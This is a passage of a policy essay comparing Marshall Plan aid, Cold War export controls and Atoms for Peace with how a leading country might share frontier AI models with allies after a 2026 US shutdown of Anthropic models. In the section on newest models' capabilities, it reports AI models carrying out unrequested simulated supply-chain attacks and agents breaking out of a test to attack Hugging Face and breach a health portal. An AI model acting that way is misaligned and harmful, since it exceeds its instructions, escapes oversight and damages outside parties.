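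Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The source was anonymous and the White House may have told London something different, but no exemption came. British officials had been closer to these models than almost anyone outside the United States. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the government's AI Security Institute had tested both before their release. Her only comment on the order was that the government was in touch with Washington and watching closely. Another speaker saw no hidden agenda in the order, since American companies had lost the models too (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

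Elsewhere the shutdown strengthened the case for domestic AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about vital systems that depend on a single provider. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports three reactions from Europe. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, said Europeans had always known that they depended on American technology but had "never really felt" it.

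The practical damage was probably much smaller than these reactions suggest. British politicians and journalists reported that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable, but it had been on sale for only three days, and few hospitals can have come to rely on it so soon. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best until that week. Most foreign users therefore had to use a slightly older model for less than three weeks. A long shutdown of every American model, after years of use, would be far more serious, and the events of June 2026 are little evidence of how a country would cope with it.

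### An order that was not about the allies

Anton Leicht, who writes on how middle powers should deal with AI, argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the administration wanted to shut the model down for domestic security reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. He thinks many foreign governments misread the order because they assumed that something so bad for them must in some way be about them. In his view, the allies were "mere collateral damage" and nobody in Washington seriously considered the effect on them.

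Leicht offers no evidence from inside the administration for that last claim, but the wording of the order fits it. A policy aimed at foreign governments would hardly have needed to cover Anthropic's own engineers in California. The administration had also been quarrelling with the company for months. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some people in the industry saw the order as further punishment.

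A quarrel with one company can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models later that month, reportedly at the government's request. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a broader turn towards control from an administration that had generally favoured deregulation. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had announced that it would scrap a rule limiting AI exports, saying the rule would stifle innovation. When officials began to restore Mythos, they gave it to American organisations but not to the allies. By then they had had two weeks to consider the allies, so Leicht's account fits the evening of 12 June better than the days that followed.

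The comparison with 1949 is not encouraging for a partner. Stikker knew why his country's aid was in danger and what would make it safe. Britain had done nothing to provoke the order of June 2026, so it had no policy to change and could only ask for an exemption. Estmark could keep every promise in its agreement and still lose its model on a Friday evening because of an argument between the leader's government and one of the leader's companies.

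### Using access as leverage

Washington does not appear to have asked Britain or the EU for anything in exchange for restoring access. The commitments came from Anthropic, which promised the US government earlier access to new models for testing, quicker warnings about flaws and computing power for joint research. The events of June 2026 are therefore evidence that a government can switch off a shared service quickly, but not an example of a leading country using that ability to force concessions from a partner.

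A leader could use it that way, and Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing can be used to coerce weaker states. The danger is hard to separate from the reason for sharing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes shared AI resources among the incentives that could bring countries without frontier AI into a safety treaty. If Estmark gets access for joining such a treaty, the threat of losing it will discourage Estmark from breaking the rules. The leader could make the same threat over a trade dispute or a vote at the United Nations. The pressure on the Netherlands was also unrelated to how the Dutch were spending their aid, though in that case the outcome was good for Indonesia.

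Metered access would make such a threat more useful than Marshall aid did. In March 1949 Acheson was talking about legislation expected in June, which left the Dutch several months to negotiate. The leader could switch off a model the same day. It could also target a cut-off more precisely than the Commerce Department did. Anthropic had to switch off everybody because it could not tell foreigners from Americans, but Estmark's ministries and hospitals would have accounts under an agreement between governments, and the leader could suspend those accounts alone. It could spare the hospitals, or move all the accounts to an older model as a warning. It could reverse any of these steps by the next morning, so it would risk less by trying a cut-off.

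A leader holds back from cutting off a partner because doing so would damage its own position. Washington was unwilling to cut off the Netherlands, partly because it needed the Dutch in the alliance, and a leader in AI also needs customers and friends. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might increase American leverage for a while but encourage allies to depend less on American AI in the long run. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable does. A partner that has lost access once has a good reason to keep one of those models ready.

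How much this restrains the leader depends on whether partners can leave. Leicht roughly estimates that a group of middle powers would need $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier model. They would have to buy the chips from American companies, and Washington could block those sales too. Despite the talk of independence in June, the EU kept asking for the American model, and ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of discussions. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

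## Sharing a technology that can also be used as a weapon

The shutdown of June 2026 began with a fear that people would use Fable to break into computers. Marshall aid seldom raised such fears. A British farmer could do little harm with an American tractor, and nobody had to watch him after delivery. But the difference is one of degree, because the Marshall Plan came with controls on goods of military value, and the United States kept its most dangerous technology to itself throughout those years.

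### Controls on Marshall goods

Congress worried that aid to Western Europe would strengthen the Soviet Union. Suppose an American mill sends special steel to Britain, and a British factory turns it into ball bearings and sells them to Poland. If the United States would have refused to export those bearings to Poland itself, the aid has created a way around US export rules. In section 117(d) of the 1948 act, Congress therefore required the head of the ECA to refuse, as far as practicable, to deliver goods that would go into such products.

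The rule covered only American supplies, and a British factory could make the same bearings from British steel, so Washington also pressed the recipients to adopt export controls like its own. The US Department of Commerce's *The Consultative Group* (1955), an internal history, dates the instruction to open these talks to August 1948. In March 1949 Harold Wilson, the British trade minister, told Parliament that his government had discussed section 117(d) with the Americans "on numerous occasions" and would put more goods under export control (Hansard, 1949).

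Britain and France drew up a joint list of goods to restrict, much shorter than the American one. In late 1949 several governments began meeting in Paris as an informal Consultative Group, and its permanent working committee, CoCom, first met in February 1950. CoCom kept common lists of goods that its members would ban from sale to the Soviet bloc, sell only in limited amounts, or monitor. Importing countries certified that listed goods had arrived and come under their own export controls, so that a cargo bound for Copenhagen could not be sent on to Leningrad.

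Some Western European countries relied on the East for grain, timber and coal, and the US Department of Commerce judged that Marshall aid made it easier for them to comply with the controls. Congress later passed the Battle Act of 1951, which provided for cutting off economic aid to any country that would not cooperate (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991, *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*). In a June 1951 statement held by the Truman Library, before the act passed, President Truman had criticized another provision for trying "to achieve by coercion what must be achieved by cooperation".

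The Marshall Plan is a reasonable precedent for attaching security conditions to aid, but its conditions concerned where goods went next. Once a machine tool was in a factory in Coventry, the Americans had little reason to care what its owner did with it, as long as neither the tool nor certain products went to the Soviet bloc. An owner who sent the tool to Moscow would no longer have it, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can send a copy without shipping or customs paperwork and keep the original.

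CoCom also had time to argue about each kind of product. In the first half of 1954 its members revised their lists, cutting the number of banned items from about 260 to about 170, and a year later they were still disagreeing about ships and metal-rolling mills. The German Marshall Fund considers today's international export-control groups too slow for AI because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly.

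### The technology Washington kept back

American, British and Canadian scientists worked together on the atomic bomb during the war. In August 1946 the McMahon Act made it a crime to give American atomic secrets to any other country, including close allies. Less than two years later Britain began receiving Marshall aid, and it went on to get more than any other country. The United States was willing to pay for Britain's machine tools while barring British scientists from atomic designs that some of them had helped create.

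Washington had reasons for caution. A 1946 spy scandal in Canada exposed a British atomic scientist as a Soviet agent. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb project before returning to Britain, turned out in 1950 to have been a Soviet spy for years. American officials also argued that an atomic plant in Britain would be insecure and hinder plans for international control.

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb alone. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022) says a handful of ministers made the decision on 8 January 1947, five months before Marshall's speech. The government was desperately short of money, and the ministers responsible for spending were not present. An official recalled on television in 1982 that Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had said, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, a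 few months after the Marshall Plan ended. Washington agreed to full atomic cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had also developed a hydrogen bomb.

The refusal to share pushed Britain, a friendly country, into an expensive programme of its own, and Britain soon had the bomb anyway. A leader in AI should take that seriously, but Britain was unusual because its scientists already knew much of what the McMahon Act withheld from them. Estmark has never built a frontier model and would find it much harder to catch up after a refusal.

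During the Marshall Plan, Washington could ship machine tools and keep its atomic designs secret. A general-purpose AI model can't be split this way. The model that writes software for Estmark's car makers can also look for weaknesses in other people's software, and both abilities come from the same weights. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can retrain it to accept them.

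### Atoms for Peace

The United States' later attempt to share atomic technology without sharing the bomb is a closer precedent for AI than the Marshall Plan. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers help other countries use atomic energy for electricity, medicine and farming. Under the resulting Atoms for Peace programme, a country could receive research reactors, fuel and training for its scientists. In return it promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and to accept safeguards, which meant keeping accounts of its nuclear material and letting inspectors check them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gradually took over most of the inspections.

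Nuclear technology was hard to share safely because its peaceful and military uses overlap. A power reactor produces plutonium as it runs, and a reprocessing plant can extract it for a bomb. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators enrich the uranium further. Physicists trained for one purpose can work on the other.

Suppliers did keep some influence over their customers, because reactors need new fuel. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller (2017) counts 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes but only 12 that made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. As early as 1957, American officials argued in a government report that their country's lead in civilian technology would help persuade other countries to accept safeguards. In 1978 the United States began to demand inspections at all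 of a customer's nuclear sites, including those it had not supplied, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992.

### Did sharing reactors spread the bomb?

Matthew Fuhrmann, another political scientist, tested the bargain statistically in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) and found that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. Even help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, had this effect. He concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

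In a second article that year, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers used them to strengthen their allies. Concern about the spread of weapons did little to explain who received help. An AI leader that shares to hold a coalition together would be similarly tempted to overlook what a useful ally might do with the technology.

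One objection is that causation could run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign agreements that bring it reactors and trained physicists. Four other researchers replied to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, has found in his own work that countries are more likely to get the bomb if they receive sensitive assistance, a narrower category that includes help with making bomb material. On that view, sharing ordinary reactors is much less risky for a supplier.

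Miller looked at countries with nuclear power programmes, meaning those running or building a power reactor. He found 28 that never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009, including Japan, Sweden and Ukraine. Seventeen countries did pursue them after 1954, the year a power reactor first supplied electricity to a grid, but only five of these had started a power programme first. Of the five, only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began pursuing weapons, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb. Countries with power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, or to succeed once they had begun.

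Miller gives two explanations. The first is that a power programme attracts attention because it involves foreign suppliers, visible buildings and regular inspections, so governments that want to avoid notice do better without one. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely undetected, while the CIA was still reporting that an Iraqi bomb would depend on getting a large reactor from abroad. The second explanation is that a country with power stations has more to lose from sanctions, which can cut off its fuel.

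Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which never led to a power station. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A test based only on power reactors would miss that route. Miller's evidence is good reason to doubt that civilian power programmes usually lead to weapons, but it is weaker evidence against Fuhrmann's warning about training and research reactors.

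Of Miller's two explanations, dependence on the supplier applies to AI much better than ease of detection. Satellites can photograph a reactor and inspectors can weigh its fuel, but a copied model gives off no heat and needs no fuel of its own. When someone uses it to look for weaknesses in a power grid, the data centre looks the same from outside. If imported fuel helped keep reactors peaceful, metered access should restrain a partner even more, because the leader can stop it at any moment. But it would also create the kind of dependence that left Europe without Mythos in June 2026.

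### What the newest models can do

How closely a leader needs to supervise shared AI depends on how much harm a user could do with it. So far, there is much more evidence of danger in hacking than in biology.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI had released its first model at the next level down, High, seven months earlier, and had applied that label as a precaution.

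Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other organisations install. Nobody had asked it to, and the victims were outside its task. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

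A simulated network may be easier to attack than a well-defended real one, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. But in July, OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test and attacked a real company, the software firm Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

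The British test is especially relevant to offer (c). A partner with its own copy of the weights can run the model without safeguards, and so can anyone who steals that copy. Even if everyone in Estmark meant well, its engineers would also have to notice when the model went beyond its instructions, a risk that machine tools didn't pose.

In biology, the best experiment so far is more reassuring. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. They found no significant uplift, meaning extra ability gained from a model. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of this year's models had appeared by early October. The lack of a statistically significant result also doesn't rule out a modest effect.

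Well-resourced attackers may be a bigger worry than beginners. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help such attackers. The company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but outsiders can't easily check a developer's assessment of its own product. For now, a leader has good grounds to treat the hacking risk as established and the biological risk as uncertain.

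### Giving trusted users more

Developers have responded by offering different versions of a model to different users. The best-known example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic started the programme with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to give the organisations that maintain the world's most important software a head start over attackers with similar tools.

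This produces tiers of access, with Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for organisations Anthropic has checked. OpenAI does something similar with Astra, whose full hacking abilities are open only to a small group of testers. Suppliers in Atoms for Peace also sold reactors to many countries while trying to stop the sale of enrichment and reprocessing plants. According to Miller, the United States wholly or partly succeeded in blocking or tightening such sales to five countries in the 1970s, including Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea.

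Tiers let a leader share more than it could with one version for everybody. Estmark's hospitals could use the public model, while the agency that protects its power grid used the stronger one. Axios's *Trump puts allies on notice* reported in July that Anthropic planned to bring 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, into Glasswing. The EU was still negotiating for Mythos and meanwhile using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

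But members of the top tier are no more independent than the public. Anthropic cut off their access in June too, and Axios noted that even after the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it could still withdraw access. Partners also have little say in who belongs to which tier. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, "rather than having something that gets imposed". CoCom's members, by contrast, negotiated their common lists, although the United States wrote most of the proposals.

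### Inspecting the chips

A leader that hands over model weights could still try to supervise the chips that run them. Chips are more like reactor fuel than models are, because they are bulky, expensive and hard to make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would promote access to AI and check that each member regulates the training of frontier models. Only countries that passed this check could import the most advanced chips.

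The suppliers would have more control over trade in AI chips than they had over nuclear trade. Belfield points out that each internationally controlled nuclear-related good is made by between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many of the steps in making AI chips are each done by only one to three companies.

In one check that Belfield describes, auditors send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be being used for something its owner hasn't declared, such as training a new frontier model. The auditors learn only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

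That would protect the privacy of patients in Estmark's hospitals, but auditors would be unable to tell a hospital's work from an attack on a neighbour's network. The scheme is designed to catch secret training, which uses enormous numbers of chips for months. Under offer (c), Estmark already has a finished model, and the danger is in how people use it. Belfield also assumes that better AI will keep needing ever more computing power, and accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if it did not.

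Theft is another problem. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company's security was yet likely to stop criminal gangs or its own staff from stealing a model. Estmark's new data centre would need better security than the leading companies had then, and it would have to keep out the spies of the leader's main rival. The Fuchs case suggests that secrets can leak through an ally that fully intends to keep them.

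### Control against independence

A leader's ability to supervise a model and a partner's ability to keep using it alone both depend on who controls the machines it runs on. The leader's companies can monitor the model and switch it off only if it runs on their own machines.

The table applies this to Estmark's three offers and adds a fourth, in which Estmark runs a narrow model on its own machines for one kind of task, such as reading medical scans. The ratings are rough judgements.

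| Offer | Independent capacity left behind | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Low to high, depending on what Estmark buys | Low, while the leader controls sales of chips and models |
| Narrow model, handed over | Moderate, but in one field only | Usually low; higher for some biology models |
| Metered access to a general model | Low | Low to moderate, since the provider can refuse requests |
| Weights of a general model, with compute | High for a few years | High, since nobody can recall the file |

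When a country shares a general-purpose AI model, the arrangement that is easiest to supervise also leaves the partner most dependent. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States rarely had to choose between supervision and its partners' independence. A British factory could keep its machine tools for decades with little harm to American security.

Proponents of strategic sharing have suggested compromises such as slowing the service down, offering a model one to three generations old, or supplying chips that can run finished models but not train new ones. Most of these reduce the danger by reducing what Estmark can do. Supplying only older models does slightly better, because the danger of handing over a model depends on what attackers can already download. If the leader waited a year before giving Estmark the weights, open-weight models would probably have caught up, and sharing the weights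 would add little danger.

It would also add little to Estmark's choices, so the chips are the valuable part. Chips are also dangerous, because a partner with more of them can run more copies of any model, including one it got from somebody else. But a leader that cares about Estmark's independence would probably do better to supply chips, with some inspection, than to hand over its newest weights.

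### Possible exceptions

Giving money seems to avoid the trade-off altogether. Estmark could spend its $2 billion a year on power stations and university courses, which would outlast the aid and be hard to use against anyone.

The exception holds as long as Estmark spends the money on something other than advanced AI. Buying a frontier model or thousands of chips needs the leader's permission, so the choice between control and independence comes up again when Estmark asks for an export licence. Estmark could also pay for its power stations with the leader's money and use the savings in its own budget to hire hackers. The leader would find that hard to prevent, although the same is true of any aid.

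Narrow medical models are a better example of useful technology that a leader can hand over permanently. A hospital could use its own computers to run a program that looks for tumours in scans, and a criminal who stole the program would gain very little. A leader can also test a narrow model more thoroughly, because there are fewer things it might do.

Some medical models carry more risk. One that predicts how a chemical will act on the body can help researchers avoid poisons or find them, and models that design proteins or viruses are more worrying still. The leader would have to judge each model separately, much as CoCom did with rolling mills and ships. Narrow models also lack most of the appeal of frontier AI, which is that one system can do thousands of different jobs. Estmark would welcome a dozen medical programs, but it probably wouldn't give up its plan for a frontier model in exchange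 for them.

Dennis and colleagues similarly regard basic digital infrastructure and applications aimed at development goals as low-risk forms of sharing that could start at once, while more ambitious schemes need further negotiation. This could greatly help countries with poor internet connections, but Estmark is richer and already has most of the infrastructure and applications.

Defensive tools are harder to classify, because a model that finds weaknesses in Estmark's software for engineers to repair will also find weaknesses in other countries' software. Proponents would offer defensive tools even to rivals, on the grounds that a country with safer computers threatens nobody, but handing over the model's weights would be about as dangerous as handing over a hacking tool.

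The leader could instead give Estmark metered access to the model, and in this case the benefits would outlast the access. Once Estmark's engineers have repaired a weakness in the software that runs the power grid, it stays repaired even if the leader closes the account. The German Marshall Fund reports that the average time to repair such weaknesses fell by roughly 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread, though other changes may have contributed. Help with these repairs is the closest a metered service comes to a Marshall Plan machine tool, because the partner keeps the result.

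Even here there are drawbacks. Software changes constantly and each change can introduce new weaknesses, so Estmark would soon want access to the model again. Published repairs can also help attackers, as the Firefox case showed. And to get the full benefit, Estmark would have to let a foreign company's model examine the code behind its hospitals, power grid and perhaps its armed forces. Estmark may prefer not to reveal its weaknesses if it fears the leader more than it fears hackers.

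## Whether the partners fear the same thing

Estmark will let the leader's model examine its hospitals and power grid if it fears the hackers more than it fears the leader. Western European governments faced a similar choice in 1947. Most feared the United States much less than they feared communism, Germany or economic collapse, so they could accept American help and its conditions without great alarm.

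A shared threat also makes the giver less worried about strengthening its partners. American officials had little reason to worry about a stronger France, because a richer France would be harder for communists to take over. The leader in AI and its partners agree much less about where the danger comes from, and many partners think part of it comes from the leader itself.

### What Europeans feared in 1947

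The United States and Western Europe only partly shared a fear of the Soviet Union when Marshall made his offer. He told his Harvard audience that the United States was acting against hunger and poverty, not against any country or doctrine. Many Europeans still thought well of the Soviet Union. In a May 1945 IFOP poll, 57% of French respondents said the Soviet Union had done most to defeat Germany, while 20% named the United States. In November 1946 the communists won 28% of the French vote, more than any other party. Communists served in the governments of France and Italy until May 1947, the month before Marshall's speech.

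French leaders also feared Germany, which had invaded their country three times in 70 years. In March 1947 Britain and France signed the Treaty of Dunkirk, promising to help each other against a new German attack. That summer the French government protested when the Americans and British prepared to let German factories produce more. American officials wanted German coal and steel for Europe's recovery, so the giver and one of its main partners disagreed over how much German industry should produce.

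Western European governments cooperated readily because they wanted American money, and soon American military protection, and they lobbied for both. *Empire by Invitation?* (Lundestad, 1986) argues that American influence expanded more strikingly than Soviet influence in the first years after the war, and that Western Europeans had largely asked for it.

The thesis explains why Washington seldom had to force itself on its partners, but an invitation doesn't reveal the motive behind it. A French minister could want Americans in Europe as protection against the Russians, as insurance against the Germans, or because France had run out of dollars. The historians Dobson and Marsh write that America's European allies after 1950 tended to treat the Cold War as important but secondary to their established interests. The neutrals Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland joined the Marshall Plan but not the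 later military alliance. The Soviet Union stayed out of the plan because it saw it as a threat.

### Prague and Berlin

Events in 1948 brought the governments closer together. In February, eight months after Marshall's speech, communists took full control of Czechoslovakia's government. The following month Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence pact, the Treaty of Brussels. The treaty still named Germany as a possible aggressor, but by then its members were at least as worried about the Soviet Union. Congress had been debating the aid for months and now passed it by large majorities.

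In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals to western Berlin, and American and British aircraft supplied the city for almost a year. Before the blockade ended, the United States, Canada and ten European countries had signed the North Atlantic Treaty.

Much of the fear that the Americans and Western Europeans shared came after the Marshall Plan was offered, and the Soviet Union did more to create it than the Americans did. Some historians think the plan helped provoke the Soviet moves behind that fear, because Stalin took it as an attempt to loosen his hold on Eastern Europe. A leader in AI can't count on its rival to create a shared fear in the same way.

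Voters changed less than governments. Italy's communists and socialists ran separately in 1946 and won about 40% of the vote combined. Their joint list won 31% in April 1948, but another 7% voted for a group dominated by moderate socialists who had broken away. The Americans had also warned that a communist victory would end Marshall aid. In France the communists still won 26% in 1951.

The Marshall Plan could work even though a quarter of French voters supported a party that regarded the United States as the enemy, partly because that party was in opposition. With AI, prime ministers and European commissioners are among those worried about the leader in AI.

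### Three fears about AI

Governments' fears about AI fall into three groups, and each leads a partner to want something different from the leader.

| Fear | Who expresses it most | What a partner with this fear wants |
|---|---|---|
| A rival state with advanced AI | American officials | A strong leader, and a share of its best tools |
| Accidents and misuse | Officials in many countries, including the United States and China | Warnings, testing and common rules |
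| The leader itself | Officials in Europe, Canada and other middle powers | Several suppliers, and models of their own |

Fear of a rival motivates much of American policy. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding pact to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI models among friendly countries. Japan, South Korea and Australia joined, and so did the EU and several European governments in June 2026. The same month, 35 countries and regions signed a looser statement on AI cooperation, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*.

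China answered in July with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence", according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

American officials did not like this. In August a Reuters report, published in The Indian Express as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories. The officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that no country could combine Pax Silica with membership of rival initiatives, though they didn't name China. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department would send it or whether officials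 might change it first.

The letter is weaker evidence of a split than it looks. Congress also threatened to cut off aid to Marshall recipients to limit their trade with the Soviet bloc, although most were American allies by then. Of the 25 countries and other signatories that RUSI counted in Pax Silica by October, only Kazakhstan had also joined WAICO. The draft does show that American officials doubted that fear of China would keep the group together without a threat of exclusion.

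Signing the pact doesn't prove that a government shares the fear either. Members gain access to joint investment projects, which would attract even a country with no strong view of China. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, use American technology where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere would like to sell them alternatives to American technology, but his description fits what the EU did in June, when it joined the pact while Washington was restricting European access to frontier models.

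Fear of accidents and misuse is more evenly spread, both inside and outside Pax Silica, because a runaway system or a criminal with a powerful model could harm any country. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The agent ran on an American company's model, and Australia is a close American ally. The American goods that Marshall Plan countries received, such as tractors, carried no such risk.

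An accident of this kind can therefore push a partner toward the United States or away from it. Australia might want closer cooperation because the United States knows the most about these systems and can regulate the companies that build them. Or it might conclude that the United States is the source of the problem.

Fear of the leader was growing before any of these incidents. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, wrote that most foreign policymakers still wanted to work with the Americans, but even Washington's most ardent allies were reconsidering their options. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* calls it reasonable for other countries to fear that an all-American AI system would increase their dependence. It reports that Europeans and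 others are turning towards "digital sovereignty", or more control over the technology they use, partly for fear that the United States might use a "kill switch" to force a diplomatic agreement.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has made the best-known case for acting on this fear. At Davos in January 2026, he urged middle powers to work together and said Canada was cooperating with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. In *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, a column in The National, McElroy (2026) linked Carney's visit to Europe that September to the idea that middle powers need a way round American policy. Carney is asking other middle powers to depend less on the strongest country, whereas the governments Lundestad studied invited it in.

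Talking about sovereignty is easier than paying to build an alternative to American suppliers. The Atlantic Council judged that, as of early 2026, a shift by governments to local suppliers was still "more a risk than a reality" for American companies. Statements by officials and think tanks are also a poor guide to what voters in partner countries fear, and those fears may matter more once a sharing agreement has to survive an election.

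### How one policy looks from two capitals

A rule the US Commerce Department announced in November 2026 shows how fear of a rival can increase fear of the leader. American officials had found that Chinese firms could use advanced American chips by renting them in data centres abroad, so the department began requiring licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

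An official in Washington would call this rule a measure against China. A Malaysian company that wants to build a data centre would say, just as accurately, that it has to wait for permission when an American competitor nearby does not. The Malaysian government would find the rule easier to accept if it also thought Chinese access to those chips was a serious danger to Malaysia.

### Why a generous offer can look like a trap

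Fear of the leader changes how a partner judges the size of a gift. Suppose free access under offer (b) is worth $2 billion a year to Estmark. Estmark comes to rely on it, tying its hospitals' software to the leader's model and letting its own AI team break up. If the access ended, Estmark would lose the $2 billion a year and also have to spend, say, $500 million a year repairing the damage, a cost it would have avoided by refusing the offer.

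If the leader then demanded a concession that cost Estmark less than $2.5 billion a year, Estmark would do better to give in than to lose access. But if the concession cost more than $2 billion a year, Estmark would be worse off than if it had never signed.

Suppose the leader doubles the free allowance to make the offer more attractive. Estmark would benefit more, but the leader could also extract a larger concession later. A government that trusts the leader will see mainly the benefit, while one that fears the leader will question the motive for the increase and may reasonably prefer the smaller offer. Offering more is the usual way to win over a reluctant partner, but it can make a partner that fears the leader more reluctant.

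French and Italian communists accused Marshall aid of being such a trap, and the pressure on the Netherlands in 1949 gives their accusation some support. But the model in offer (b) gives the leader much more leverage than machine tools did, and an exclusivity condition would increase it by removing the partner's other suppliers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, called the terms in the State Department's draft "leverage dressed as a club membership". That description is hostile, but someone at Estmark's cabinet meeting would probably make the same criticism.

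A partner that feared the rival enough would accept this risk. Britain and France lived with a great deal of American influence after 1948 because they thought the alternative was worse. But the leader can't make Estmark fear the rival that much by improving the offer.

### Could a common fear still form?

Proponents of sharing can reasonably reply that a leader doesn't have to wait until everyone fears the same thing before making an offer. Marshall gave his speech in 1947, and the shared fear came later, with the events of 1948.

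Something like this has begun to happen between the United States and China. In 2024 an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss the dangers of advanced AI with Chinese officials. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese side dismissed the American concerns as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two governments agreed that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, but the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in taking the talks further.

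Officials changed their minds in the spring of 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create one for serious AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, but they did not agree on what to call the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government on an "AI Dialogue".

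The plans became a little more specific in November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

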